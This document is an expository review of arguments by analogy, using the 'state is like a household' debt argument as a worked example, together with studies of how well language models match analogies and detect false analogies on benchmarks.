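# Can language models detect flawed analogical arguments and argue against them fairly?

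## What an argument by analogy claims and how it fails

In an argument by analogy, someone claims that what is true of one case is also true of another because the two are alike. People argue this way in courts, laboratories and election campaigns, and philosophers since Aristotle have tried to work out what makes some of these arguments good and others bad. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write and assess such arguments too. Whether they can detect flawed analogies and argue against them fairly matters for AI debates, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge, because a false analogy could persuade the judge to choose the wrong side.

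One political argument illustrates most of what a judge of analogies would need to understand. The argument is that a state is like a household, and a household that keeps overspending goes bankrupt, so a state that keeps overspending will go bankrupt too. It is old and still in use. In November 2025, the week before a British budget, a critic published a video and a blog post against it, Tax Research UK's *Why the government is nothing like a household* (2025).

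### The form of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form. There is a familiar case, the source (S), and a disputed case, the target (T). S and T share certain features, P1 to Pn. S has a further feature, Q. Therefore T has Q as well, or something close to it. The household argument fits the form like this:

| | Household (source) | State (target) |
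| --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | has an income, from wages | has an income, from taxes |
| P2 | can spend more than its income | can spend more than its income |
| P3 | borrows to cover the gap | borrows to cover the gap |
| P4 | owes interest on what it borrows | owes interest on what it borrows |
| Q | goes bankrupt if it keeps overspending | will go bankrupt if it keeps overspending (the conclusion) |

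The philosopher Mary Hesse introduced this layout in 1966. Each row shows a likeness between the two cases, and each column shows the connection within one case between the shared features and Q. The household argument states the likenesses but not the connection between them and Q.

An argument by analogy never guarantees its conclusion, even when every premise is true, so falling short of proof does not by itself make one flawed. Such arguments are defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn them, and *When Figurative Analogies Fail* (2010) quotes the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and colleagues calling the whole pattern "inherently weak". This weakness matters more when the conclusion is bolder. In 1785 Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that several have moons, and that they turn on an axis. He concluded only that it was "not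 unreasonable" to think that they might have inhabitants. "A state will go bankrupt" is a much bolder conclusion and needs more support.

### Why counting likenesses is not enough

John Stuart Mill judged an analogy by weighing known agreements against known differences. On his account, if two things agree in nine properties out of ten, the probability that they agree in some further property is 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections to this method. First, there is no settled way of counting properties. (A household's mortgage, overdraft and credit card could count as one likeness to a state's borrowing or as three.) Second, the properties that come up in an argument are not a random sample, because an advocate highlights the likenesses and a critic highlights the differences. This second problem would be at its worst in a debate between two AI systems, since each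 side's job is to select the properties that support its case.

Some similarities give an analogical argument no support. In an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Everything has the relation to itself, the relation holds in both directions, and if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too. The example is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace counting similarities with a better measure of overall fit, because the match here is between relations. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy by this kind of match, and structure-mapping theory rests on it.

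Whether a likeness is relevant also depends on the conclusion. In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), Davies and Russell compare two cars of the same make, model and year. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's very probably is too, but we can't infer the colour of Bob's car from the colour of John's. Both inferences start from the same likeness, so the amount of likeness cannot explain why only the first is good.

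### What has to connect the likeness to the conclusion

Paul Bartha's 2010 "articulation model", described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts with the connections between features within the source rather than the similarities between the source and the target. It has two conditions. First, the source must contain a clear connection between the shared features and the inferred feature Q, which Bartha calls the prior association. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, meaning that no critical difference prevents it. Bartha calls this the potential for generalization.

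Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, one might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To assess this analogy, Bartha would take the proof about rectangles, list the concepts and assumptions it uses, and check whether any is known to have no counterpart in three dimensions. The overall similarity of rectangles to boxes doesn't matter, and neither do differences that play no part in the proof, however many there are.

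For the household, the counterpart of the proof is an account of why overspending ends in bankruptcy. Roughly, a household that spends more than it earns borrows the difference, and debt and interest pile up until lenders refuse to lend more. Bills then fall due in money that the household has no way of getting, so it cannot pay. The last step relies on the fact that a household cannot make the money it owes, which is not among P1 to P4. Anyone who wants to apply the conclusion to a state has to check whether the state can make the money it owes.

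Davies and Russell ask for more than this. They look for background knowledge that would make the inference deductively valid, and they find it in what they call a determination rule. In its simplest form it reads:

(∀x P(x) ⇒ Q(x)) ∨ (∀x P(x) ⇒ ¬Q(x))

Under this rule, either everything with P has Q, or nothing with P has Q. P therefore determines whether Q holds, but the rule alone doesn't establish which alternative is true. The source, S, has both P and Q, which rules out the second. Everything with P therefore has Q, including the target, T. A more general version covers quantities. If cars that agree in make, model, design, engine, condition and year always agree in value, then the value of one car gives the value of any other that matches it in those six respects. The same inference doesn't work for paint colour, because those six properties don't determine it.

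The rule has to be weaker than "everything with P has Q", or the source would be unnecessary. Someone who already knew that every persistent overspender goes bankrupt could apply that rule directly to the state, without comparing it to a household. Davies and Russell call this the non-redundancy problem.

A determination rule for bankruptcy would have to include at least the size of the shortfall, the willingness of lenders, and whether the borrower can issue the currency it owes. The United States government can issue that currency and a household cannot, so the rule does not justify inferring that what bankrupts a household would also bankrupt the government.

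For most real arguments, nobody has a determination rule. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which pharmacologists had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and it turned out to be an effective painkiller. His guess was reasonable even though he had no list of all the factors that determine what a drug does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that establishing a determination rule is at least as hard as justifying the analogy itself. Bartha's conditions are less demanding but also vaguer. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, a later article in the journal *Dialogue*, objects that they rely on ambiguous notions such as "essential" and "critical", and that they don't make clear why the source is needed at all. It also criticises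 Davies and Russell's account for being purely deductive. Still, the two proposals work well enough together for assessing someone else's argument. A determination rule shows what a complete defence of the analogy would look like, and when there isn't one, a critic can use Bartha's conditions to decide where to look.

### Walton's critical questions

Walton approached analogy as one of many argumentation schemes, which are reusable patterns of everyday reasoning; appeal to expert opinion is another. Each scheme comes with critical questions, checks that an argument of that kind must survive to count as sound. The scheme for analogy, as Walton (2014), in *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy*, gives it, has two premises: case C1 is generally similar to case C2, and a statement A is true in C1. The conclusion is that A is true in C2. Three questions go with it:

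1. Do C1 and C2 differ in ways that would tend to undermine the force of the similarity?
2. Is A the right conclusion to draw in C1?
3. Does some other case, C3, also resemble C1 and yet call for a conclusion other than A?

Asking question 1 of the household argument brings up the currency. Question 2 is about the household alone. *Story Similarity in Arguments from Analogy* (Walton, 2012) explains it as a check on whether the details of the source justify the conclusion there. They may not, since a household whose income grows as fast as its debts can go on borrowing for a long time. Question 3 is about counter-analogies, such as a state that has borrowed for generations and never defaulted. In Walton's wording the third case resembles the source, but in the accompanying diagram it resembles the target. The diagram seems the better guide, since another state's record counts against the conclusion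 because that state resembles the target.

Question 1 gives no test for which differences undermine an argument. Walton's second scheme partly addresses this by listing the features that two cases share and weighting each by its relevance, so that an irrelevant feature gets no weight. But someone still has to decide which features are relevant, and the most useful question for deciding that is still Bartha's question of why Q holds in the source.

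A relevant difference may also limit the cases an argument covers without refuting it. In 1971 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined music lovers kidnapping a person and connecting them to a dying violinist, who needs the person's kidneys for nine months. Most readers agree that the person may disconnect the violinist, and Thomson drew the parallel conclusion about ending a pregnancy. Walton observes that the kidnapped person did nothing to cause the situation, so the analogy applies only where the woman had no choice about becoming pregnant, as in cases of rape.

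### Three ways to go wrong

An argument by analogy may contain a false statement about one of its two cases. For example, "Households that borrow go bankrupt" is false, since most people with a mortgage pay it off, so it can't support a conclusion about states, however similar states are to households. Looking up the facts is enough to expose this kind of factual error.

An argument by analogy can also fail because the likeness has no bearing on Q. States and households both draw up budgets, and people in both quarrel over money. Neither fact explains why households go bankrupt, so neither gives any reason to expect a state to.

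An argument by analogy can also fail when the similarities are real and relevant but the arguer leaves out a difference that defeats them. The usual argument that a state can go bankrupt like a household has this fault when the state issues the currency it owes. Both have income, spending, borrowing and interest, which are all relevant to bankruptcy, but the state can create the money it owes and a household can't.

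The term "false analogy" covers irrelevant similarities and omitted differences. Both can occur in an argument whose premises are all true, as in the table above, so a judge can't detect them by checking each premise for accuracy. This makes them harder to catch than factual errors.

### Where the household analogy breaks, and where it holds

*Why health care matters and the current debt does not*, a 2011 article published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, makes the central point that the US government "can never become insolvent, i.e., unable to pay its bills", because it is the sole maker of dollars and its debts are in dollars (quoted by the blogger Mike the Mad Biologist, 2012, in *No, We Can't Run Out of Money*). Businesses and individuals don't have this protection.

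Many states also lack control over the currency they borrow in. *A Fragile Eurozone in Search of a Better Governance* (2012) contrasts Britain, which borrows in a currency it controls, with Spain, which borrows in euros, which it does not control. Financial markets can force a country in Spain's position into default, but cannot easily do this to a country in Britain's. Gros draws the same distinction in *EMF or bust*, using a longer history. The rich countries of the OECD avoided outright default for sixty years because they borrowed in their own money and could print more of it. Emerging economies mostly could not borrow abroad in their own money, and had to default when they ran out of dollars. In Gros's view, countries that adopted the euro put themselves in the same position as those emerging economies.

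So the analogy is stronger for a state that borrows in a foreign currency. Like a household, such a state can default because it owes money it cannot create, and the argument's conclusion is then a serious warning.

The figures roughly fit this. According to the Bank of Canada (2025), Venezuela was in default on US$53 billion of foreign-currency bonds in 2024, Russia on US$49 billion and Lebanon on US$43 billion. Local-currency debt in default totalled US$5.4 billion, nearly all of it Ethiopia's and the rest Argentina's. These are totals, not default rates, and the local-currency total had been US$27 billion a year earlier. So states do sometimes default on debt in their own currency. A government that can create the money can still decide not to pay, and "never" in the St. Louis article refers to the ability to pay.

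The Levy Economics Institute (2024) lists other differences between states and households: households and firms have a limited lifespan, and they cannot levy taxes, issue currency or demand that people pay taxes in it. The relevant difference is the one that interrupts the path to bankruptcy, which is the power to issue the currency in which the debt is owed. A long lifespan does not interrupt it on its own, since a state can exist for centuries and still be short of dollars next month. The power to tax helps by raising income, but that income is in local money. Argentina, which had tied its peso to the dollar, could levy taxes in 2001 and still defaulted once its dollars drained away.

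Evidence on whether the household analogy persuades people is mixed. Barnes and Hicks (2022), in *Are Policy Analogies Persuasive?*, ran surveys and experiments in Britain and found no sign that the analogy changes what people want done about the government budget. People who already favoured cuts endorsed it afterwards as a justification. In *Metaphorical Accounting*, by contrast, American researchers gave everyone the same information and varied only whether they described the federal budget as like or unlike a household's. Readers of the "like" version thought a presidential candidate's personal finances more relevant. The two findings are compatible, since an analogy could change what people think is relevant without changing their opinion on the deficit. Walton reports what looks like a far bigger effect in the lawsuit over Karen Silkwood, a worker contaminated with plutonium from a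 Kerr-McGee plant. Her family's lawyer compared the company to a man whose lion escapes from a well-built cage, and the jury found the company liable for more than ten million dollars. But this was a single trial, with no comparison jury that heard the case without the analogy.

### Parallel arguments, category arguments and fair replies

A parallel argument has the same logical form as another argument but a different subject. One parallel to the household argument is that the sea is like a bath, and a bath with the tap left running overflows, so the sea, with rivers always running into it, will overflow too. The conclusion is plainly false, and a critic who uses this argument to discredit the household argument is attempting a refutation by parallel.

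A category argument concludes that a thing has some property, or deserves some judgement, because it belongs to a category. For example, someone might argue that the state ought to pay off the national debt because it is a debt and people ought to pay off their debts. This argument places the case in a class, whereas the household argument compares it with another case.

A fair reply to an argument by analogy restates the argument accurately, grants what is right in it, and bases its objection on a difference that affects the conclusion. A fair reply to the household argument might first grant that states and households both borrow when they spend more than they take in, owe interest, and can borrow more than is wise. But a household goes bankrupt because it owes money it cannot create, while the United States owes dollars, which it can create. Overspending therefore cannot force the United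 States into bankruptcy in that way, although it may do other harm, such as causing inflation. The warning about bankruptcy still applies to a state that owes a currency it does not control.

Critics can easily fall short of this. A critic who answers that governments outlive people has identified a real difference, but it doesn't affect the conclusion. One who responds as if the arguer had said that states should never borrow is answering a different argument. Critics also make a mistake if they conclude that deficits are harmless because the analogy fails, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion and there may be better arguments for a similar one. For example, the St. Louis article that holds that the US government cannot become insolvent also states that federal spending has long been on an unsustainable path.

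## How well models match relations instead of surface features

To judge the household argument, a reader must first work out what in a state corresponds to what in a household. Taxes correspond to wages, and the investors who buy government bonds correspond to the bank that grants an overdraft. Psychologists have studied this kind of matching for more than forty years, and researchers have repeatedly tested language models on it since 2023. Early models often chose whatever looked similar on the surface. Strong recent models mostly don't, but they still make some mistakes.

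### Structure-mapping theory

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed structure-mapping theory in 1983 to explain how people draw analogies. According to the theory, people pair objects by their roles. The electron in a hydrogen atom pairs with a planet because each moves around something at the centre, and their difference in size doesn't matter. The pairing is one-to-one, so an electron that pairs with a planet cannot also pair with the sun.

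According to the theory, people prefer to match whole systems of connected relations over isolated ones. "The state owes money to investors" matches "the household owes money to a bank", but a single match like this is easy to find because many situations involve a debt. A chain of relations is harder to match by accident. For example, spending above income leads to borrowing, which leads to interest, which leads to more borrowing.

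Things can also look alike without playing the same roles. *STORYANALOGY* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses the theory to sort comparisons by whether the objects match, the relations match, or both. The solar system and another star system match in both, so they are literally similar. The solar system and the atom match only in their relations, so they are analogous. A match only in objects is called mere appearance, and it can fool a careless reader.

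In 1993 Gentner and two colleagues published a set of 18 story problems that researchers still use. Each has a source story, a true analogue and a false one. Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, reprint one about an angry teacher:

| | Source | True analogue | False analogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The wish | Mrs. Jackson, a teacher, wants a raise | McGhee, a sailor, wants time on land | McGhee wants time on land |
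| The refusal | The principal raises his own pay and nobody else's | The captain takes a vacation and keeps the crew aboard | The captain takes a vacation and keeps the crew aboard |
| The attack | She burns the principal's office | He blows up the captain's cabin | He tries to blow up the captain's cabin |
| Cause of the attack | Revenge for the refusal | Revenge for the refusal | Impatience, before any refusal |

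The two sailor stories have the same characters and nearly the same events. A reader can tell them apart only by working out what caused what. In the false analogue, the attack comes first, and the captain then keeps the crew aboard to repair the damage.

The theory doesn't explain how people decide which relations are relevant. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) repeat this old criticism in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, pointing out that the theory starts from descriptions in which someone has already picked out the relations. This matters for arguments because the arguer usually supplies the description. For example, an arguer might say that a state that sells bonds "borrows to cover the gap", just as a household does. The match would be less close if the description also mentioned that the state issues the money it borrows.

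### The dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 had an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, meaning that nobody had trained it to do so. They tested it on word analogies, number grids, letter strings and Gentner's stories. In letter-string problems, the solver sees "a b c d" change to "a b c e" and has to change "i j k l" in the same way (most people answer "i j k m"). GPT-3 beat the average of 57 university students on most types of letter-string problem. It did worse than people on the stories, scoring 0.67 to their 0.85, according to Inani and colleagues.

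Critics suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar problems in its training data. Damian Hodel and Jevin West shuffled the alphabet, printed the new order in the prompt, and found that GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly every type of problem. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested this more systematically in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave the problems to 263 people and three GPT models. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% correct across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about as well on the altered alphabets as on the ordinary one, whereas the models' scores fell, especially with symbols. On harder problems, people and models both did badly, and the contrast was weaker.

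In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) responded to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, since the solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models count badly. When they gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, it used code to look up the positions without being told to, and did about as well as people. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse. About 46% of the errors followed some other valid rule, similar to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found among people.

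Lewis and Mitchell replied that the puzzles can be solved without counting. In one shuffled alphabet, "n" comes right after "t" and "s" right after "c". So if "b f z t" becomes "b f z n", then "p d i c" becomes "p d i s", and the fact that "p" is the 21st letter doesn't matter. GPT-4 could also identify neighboring letters in the changed alphabets. When asked directly for the letter before or after a given one, it was right at least 97% of the time. Lewis and Mitchell add that converting letters to numbers turns the puzzle into familiar arithmetic, and that code helped less with problems about sorting letters or repairing a sequence.

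Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could find the rule once it had help with the letters' positions, so failing with an unfamiliar alphabet does not prove that a model cannot reason by analogy. Lewis and Mitchell showed that a model's good score on the familiar version of a problem does not predict its score on an unfamiliar version.

Counting is a less convincing explanation for the rest of Lewis and Mitchell's results. In the number grids, the solver fills a blank, which was always at the bottom right in Webb's original version. Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank and also replaced the digits with symbols. For the stories, they swapped the order of the two answers and rewrote the true analogues, which had often copied the source story sentence by sentence. In one problem, a hungry mule cannot reach some pears that he suspects are rotten, and in the true analogue a girl cannot afford some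 records that she suspects are bad. The original analogue follows the mule's story step by step, while the rewritten one tells the girl's story in three sentences.

| Test | People | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number grids, original | 72% | 81% |
| Number grids, blank moved | 77% | 48% |
| Number grids, symbols for digits | 70% | 79% |
| Stories, true analogue listed first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories, true analogue listed second | 78% | 72% |
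| Stories, original wording (both orders) | 78% | 86% |
| Stories, true analogue rewritten (both orders) | 70% | 72% |

GPT-4's score on the grids fell by 33 points when the blank moved, even though it could identify where the blank was. On the stories, its average was no worse than people's, before or after they were rewritten. The rewriting lowered GPT-4's score by 14 points and people's by 8, but with only 18 stories that difference could be chance. Unlike people, GPT-4 was affected by the order of the answers. This effect also appears in Webb's own data, where GPT-4 got 16 of 18 right with the true analogue first and 11 of 18 with it second.

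Musker and colleagues invented their own puzzles to avoid familiar ones. A solver might see "square" paired with "C C C", "rectangle" with "c c c" and "circle" with "C C", and have to give the symbols for "oval". GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-405B did not differ significantly from people on the basic version. Scrambling the order of the rows lowered all three models' scores but left people's about the same. When the words were unrelated to each other, people mostly ignored them and completed the pattern of symbols, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 did much worse than they had with no words at all. This error is worrying if models are to judge analogies, because that requires ignoring irrelevant similarities.

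### Stories with misleading alternatives

Cheng and colleagues tested whether models would choose a story with matching relations over one with matching objects. Their collection has about 24,000 pairs of very short stories, which a language model mostly wrote and people rated for similarity. In one multiple-choice question, the source story is about acid in rainwater breaking down rock, where plants then grow. The right answer is about salt water eroding metal, where corals then thrive. A tempting wrong answer is about plant roots breaking up rock.

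People got 85.7% of the questions right, and GPT-3.5 got 37.1%. GPT-3.5 chose the wrong answer that shared surface features with the source 55.8% of the time. It rarely chose either of the two unrelated answers, so it was matching surface features rather than guessing at random. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had reported human-level analogy in the same model, text-davinci-003, which they called GPT-3. Its apparent ability therefore depended heavily on whether the wrong answers shared surface features with the source.

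Scores also depended on the prompt's wording. GPT-3.5 scored about 34% when the prompt just asked for the best analogy and 44% when it explained structure-mapping theory. The same explanation raised ChatGPT's score by only about four points.

Analogies are also harder to match in longer texts. *ANALOBENCH* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts with 340 short texts written by people, such as "You can't pour from an empty cup", which matches "A fallen tree cannot provide shade". GPT-4 then expanded them into stories of about 10 and 30 sentences. With four options, GPT-4 scored 89.1% on single sentences, 66.5% on the 10-sentence stories and 60.7% on the 30-sentence ones. People scored 96.0%, 72.5% and 73.3%. The human scores are rough, since they come from 50 questions or fewer at each length, and three people discussed their disagreements before settling on an answer. The wrong options came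 from unrelated groups of stories, so the test measures whether a model can find shared relations among many details, not whether it can reject a deliberate lookalike. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 also had to pick analogues out of 200 stories, and both did little better than chance, except for GPT-4 Turbo on single sentences.

Inani and colleagues reused Gentner's 18 problems to test somewhat newer models. They ran each problem 100 times and put the true analogue first in half of the runs, so that any order effect would average out. They also tried a two-step prompt, in which the model first wrote hints for itself and then answered with the hints in view. For the teacher story, the model noted in its hints that both Mrs. Jackson and the sailor in the true analogue act in revenge for an unfair decision.

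| | Plain prompt | With its own hints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 92% |
| People | 85% | not tested |

Every model improved when it spelled out the causes, and the two larger ones scored higher than humans. Answer order may explain part of the gain, because the template that asked for hints listed the true analogue first, and GPT-4 did better with that order in Lewis and Mitchell's test. The sample hints also come close to stating the answer, so the second step may add little.

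Scores around 80% on these problems also call for caution because a simpler method does almost as well. Inani and colleagues used BERT, a much older language model, to turn each story into a list of numbers, then checked which candidate's numbers were closer to the source's. This method picked the true analogue 78% of the time without explicitly matching roles or causes. The stories have also been in print since 1993, so newer models' training data may include them.

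In one problem that the models still found hard, a mockingbird sings for a squirrel, hoping to get food, and the squirrel refuses because the singing is terrible. In both candidate stories, a son gives his mother a present, hoping for a loan, and she refuses. The stories differ only in her reason, which is that the present is junk in the true analogue and that her son has wasted his time in the false one.

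### Whether the brittleness persists in 2026

Small models still have trouble matching relations when surface features are misleading. Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on stories that illustrate proverbs. In one example, the source is about trouble at work that ends well. The false analogue is also about work but ends in rejection, and the true one is about a couple who overcome their troubles and reach their second anniversary. When the true analogue had little surface resemblance to the source, the two models scored between 41% and 52%, where guessing would give 50%. Asking Qwen to reason step by step raised its score from 52% to 79% when the true analogue resembled the source, but lowered it from 52% to 42% when it did not. The models read lists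 of events extracted from the stories, which may have made the task harder.

Larger models do far better than small ones. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig et al., 2026) used the same collection of proverb stories but made the test harder, because the usual three-story version had proved "trivially solvable" in early trials. Each model scored how well 20 candidate stories matched a source story, and some of the wrong candidates resembled the source only on the surface. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both reached a mean average precision of about 0.82, where 1 means that every true analogue ranks above every other story. Small Llama models reached about 0.35. The two stronger models ranked a true analogue above a wrong candidate in about 89% of paired comparisons. Some of their remaining errors may come from the answer key, which counts two stories as analogous only if they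 illustrate the same proverb.

Tests with pictures give similar evidence. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) gave models that read images a choice between a picture with the right relation and one with the same objects. In one test, the relation was number. The right answer showed three green circles, which matched the samples only in count, and the wrong one showed five red squares, which matched a sample in colour and shape but not in count. Larger open models chose the relation much more often than smaller ones from the same family. Three frontier models had perfect or near-perfect scores on patterns of colour and size, but not on number.

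The preference for surface features has weakened a lot in strong models but hasn't quite disappeared. It is less clear whether the order effect has changed. McGovern and colleagues shuffled their candidates, which keeps order from biasing the average but doesn't measure how much order matters. GPT-4's tendency to favour the first answer is therefore a reason to test newer models in both orders, but it doesn't show that they have the same tendency.

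### What a correct match leaves open

All of these tests require a model to pick the matching case or complete a pattern, but it never has to judge whether a conclusion about one case follows from the other. In the teacher's story, for instance, Mrs. Jackson also goes to a bar after the fire and gets drunk. A model that picks the right sailor story has matched the refusal, the anger and the revenge, but it hasn't had to consider whether McGhee probably got drunk too. The matching events give little reason to think he did.

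The household argument could easily pass a matching test. Its objects pair one-to-one, its relations form a connected chain, and a household looks nothing like a state, so the match doesn't depend on surface likeness. A model could set out the whole correspondence correctly without checking whether the two cases differ in a way that undermines the argument, which is Walton's first critical question. The state's power to issue the currency has no counterpart in the household, so matching parts alone gives a model no reason to mention it.

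## How well models tell a false analogy from a sound one

A model that checks arguments must decide whether an argument is fallacious, which researchers call detection, and name the fallacy, which they call classification. A model can do one well and the other badly. It might correctly call the argument that a government must budget like a household a false analogy when someone applies it to the United States, then wrongly give the same verdict for Lebanon, which can run out of the dollars it owes. Calling a sound argument fallacious is known as over-flagging. The usual measure is the false-positive rate, the share of sound arguments that a model flags.

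Models from 2024 and 2025 could identify most of the false analogies that researchers showed them. Models have had more trouble avoiding calling sound arguments flawed, though how much more depends on the wording of the question.

### Naming false analogies in joke questions

In *Socrates or Smartypants*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a collection called SmartyPat-Bench from a Reddit forum where people ask deliberately bad science questions. They kept 502 of the 2,500 most upvoted posts and labelled each with one or more of 14 fallacy types. False analogy is among the three most common types, and one example reads "If coconuts have hair and produce milk, why aren't they mammals?"

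They also generated new examples, 20 for each of 11 types. For each type they wrote a logical rule, had Claude 3.7 supply facts that fit it, and had a model turn the results into sentences. The rule for false analogy amounts to this:

A ≠ B, has(A, X), has(B, X), has(A, Y), not has(B, Y)

In a false analogy, someone concludes that B has property Y because A has Y and both share property X, when B does not in fact have Y. In the researchers' example, "kid" and "kidney" share three letters and kids grow into adults, so kidneys should grow up too.

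The rule's weakness is that it requires the conclusion to be false but doesn't require the likeness to be irrelevant. By this standard, Schaumann's reasonable guess that meperidine would act like morphine would have counted as a false analogy if the drug hadn't worked. A model can also pass by knowing that kidneys don't grow up, without working out what is wrong with the inference.

Xu and colleagues tested nine models. The table shows the share of false analogies each named correctly. The three marked with an asterisk are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

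| Model | Reddit posts | Generated items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 95% |
| o3-mini* | 75% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 | 75% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 | 60% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7, extended thinking* | 69% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 95% |
| DeepSeek R1* | 74% | 65% |
| Grok-2 | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 100% |

These scores are higher than those for most other fallacy types. On average, the models named 82% of false analogies but only 8% of contextomies, which are quotations taken out of context. The scoring was generous, though, because a model could list several fallacies for one post and got credit if false analogy appeared anywhere in the list. The models listed between 2.3 and 3.7 fallacies per post on average. The generated scores are also rough, since each item is worth five points.

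To measure false alarms, Xu and colleagues mixed in 502 sound sentences of similar length from ordinary web pages. All nine models missed very few fallacies, but they flagged many of the sound sentences, and the reasoning models tended to flag more than models such as DeepSeek V3 and Grok-2. Claude 3.7, for example, flagged as too general the advice that beginners should start with a flat board. The prompt may be part of the problem, because it described its inputs as "sentences with logical errors" before asking whether there was an error, and a model that accepted that description would flag every sentence.

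The sound sentences are also an easy comparison in one respect, because Xu and colleagues matched them to the jokes for length but not for kind of reasoning. A model could tell the coconut question from a sentence about surfboards and still be unable to tell it from a sound analogy.

Models score much lower at naming fallacies on some other material. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 older datasets into 46 tasks on argument. It scores the classification tasks by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. It gives three models separate scores for naming fallacies. On LOGIC, a collection drawn largely from educational quizzes, Llama 3.3 70B did best, scoring 0.51 when the prompt included worked examples. On presidential debates, where a model also had to mark the exact passage, none of the three scored above 0.13. Deciding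 whether a comment contained a personal attack was far easier, and the same Llama model scored 0.87. LOGIC has no separate class for false analogy, so these scores are only background on how well models detect it.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps models name fallacies. In ArgBench, telling Llama 3.3 to think step by step lowered its LOGIC score from 0.48 to 0.30. Qwen3-32B also did worse with this prompt, but it reached its output limit before answering 78% of the argument-reasoning items, so its result partly reflects that limit. Xu and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally better at naming fallacies, but their figures show no clear advantage for false analogy. Extended thinking raised Claude 3.7's score by nine points on the Reddit posts and lowered it by fifteen points on the generated items, a difference of three items out of 20.

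### How people do, and what counts as a fallacy

People also find it hard to name fallacies. In *MAFALDA*, Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) hand-labelled 200 texts from Reddit, quizzes and American political debates, using 23 fallacy types. They accepted more than one label where reasonable readers could differ. For example, the argument that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one could be false causality or an oversimplified account of a real cause.

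Four people who had not worked on the labels then annotated 20 of the texts. The table gives their F1 scores and those of GPT-3.5, the best model tested.

| | Deciding whether there is a fallacy | Naming it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, 20 texts | 0.749 | 0.186 |
| GPT-3.5, same 20 texts | 0.338 | 0.034 |
| GPT-3.5, all 200 texts | 0.627 | 0.138 |
| Random guessing, all 200 texts | 0.435 | 0.010 |

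In a fair comparison, on the same 20 texts, people did far better than GPT-3.5 at deciding whether there was a fallacy. People scored low at naming the fallacy, partly because they also had to mark the right sentences. They agreed with each other even less than with the official labels. When Helwe and colleagues used one annotator's answers as the key, the others averaged between 0.09 and 0.14. So a model that gives a different name from the answer key may still have identified what is wrong with the argument. These scores come from a 2023 model and a small sample, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

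These results are even less informative about analogies. The 200 texts contain 12 passages labelled false analogy, but none is in the sample that four people annotated, so there is no human score for this class, although three of the four used the label once each. GPT-3.5 used it six times in the whole collection, while Falcon 7B, the weakest model at naming fallacies, used it 127 times.

Helwe and colleagues' example of a false analogy resembles the household argument. Someone opposes spending on space exploration because it is like a person in debt paying for a fancy vacation. Their template for a false analogy adds that the two things are not really much alike, but overall likeness is the wrong test for an analogy. A better objection is that space exploration, unlike a vacation, might bring a return.

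Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as "an argument where the premises do not entail the conclusion", and they put this general definition in the models' prompt. The premises of even a very good analogy do not entail its conclusion, so a model that followed the prompt literally would flag every analogy as a fallacy.

### Sound arguments that look like fallacies

A good test of detection needs sound arguments that resemble fallacious ones. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, looked for such arguments in four standard benchmarks, including MAFALDA. Two annotators examined 183 items that the benchmarks list as free of fallacies and found three such arguments. The rest were unrelated kinds of argument or not arguments at all. In the sample from Argotario, a benchmark built from a game, 65% of the items were fragments, questions,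 off-topic remarks or similar material. A model can avoid flagging these items as fallacies simply because they look nothing like one.

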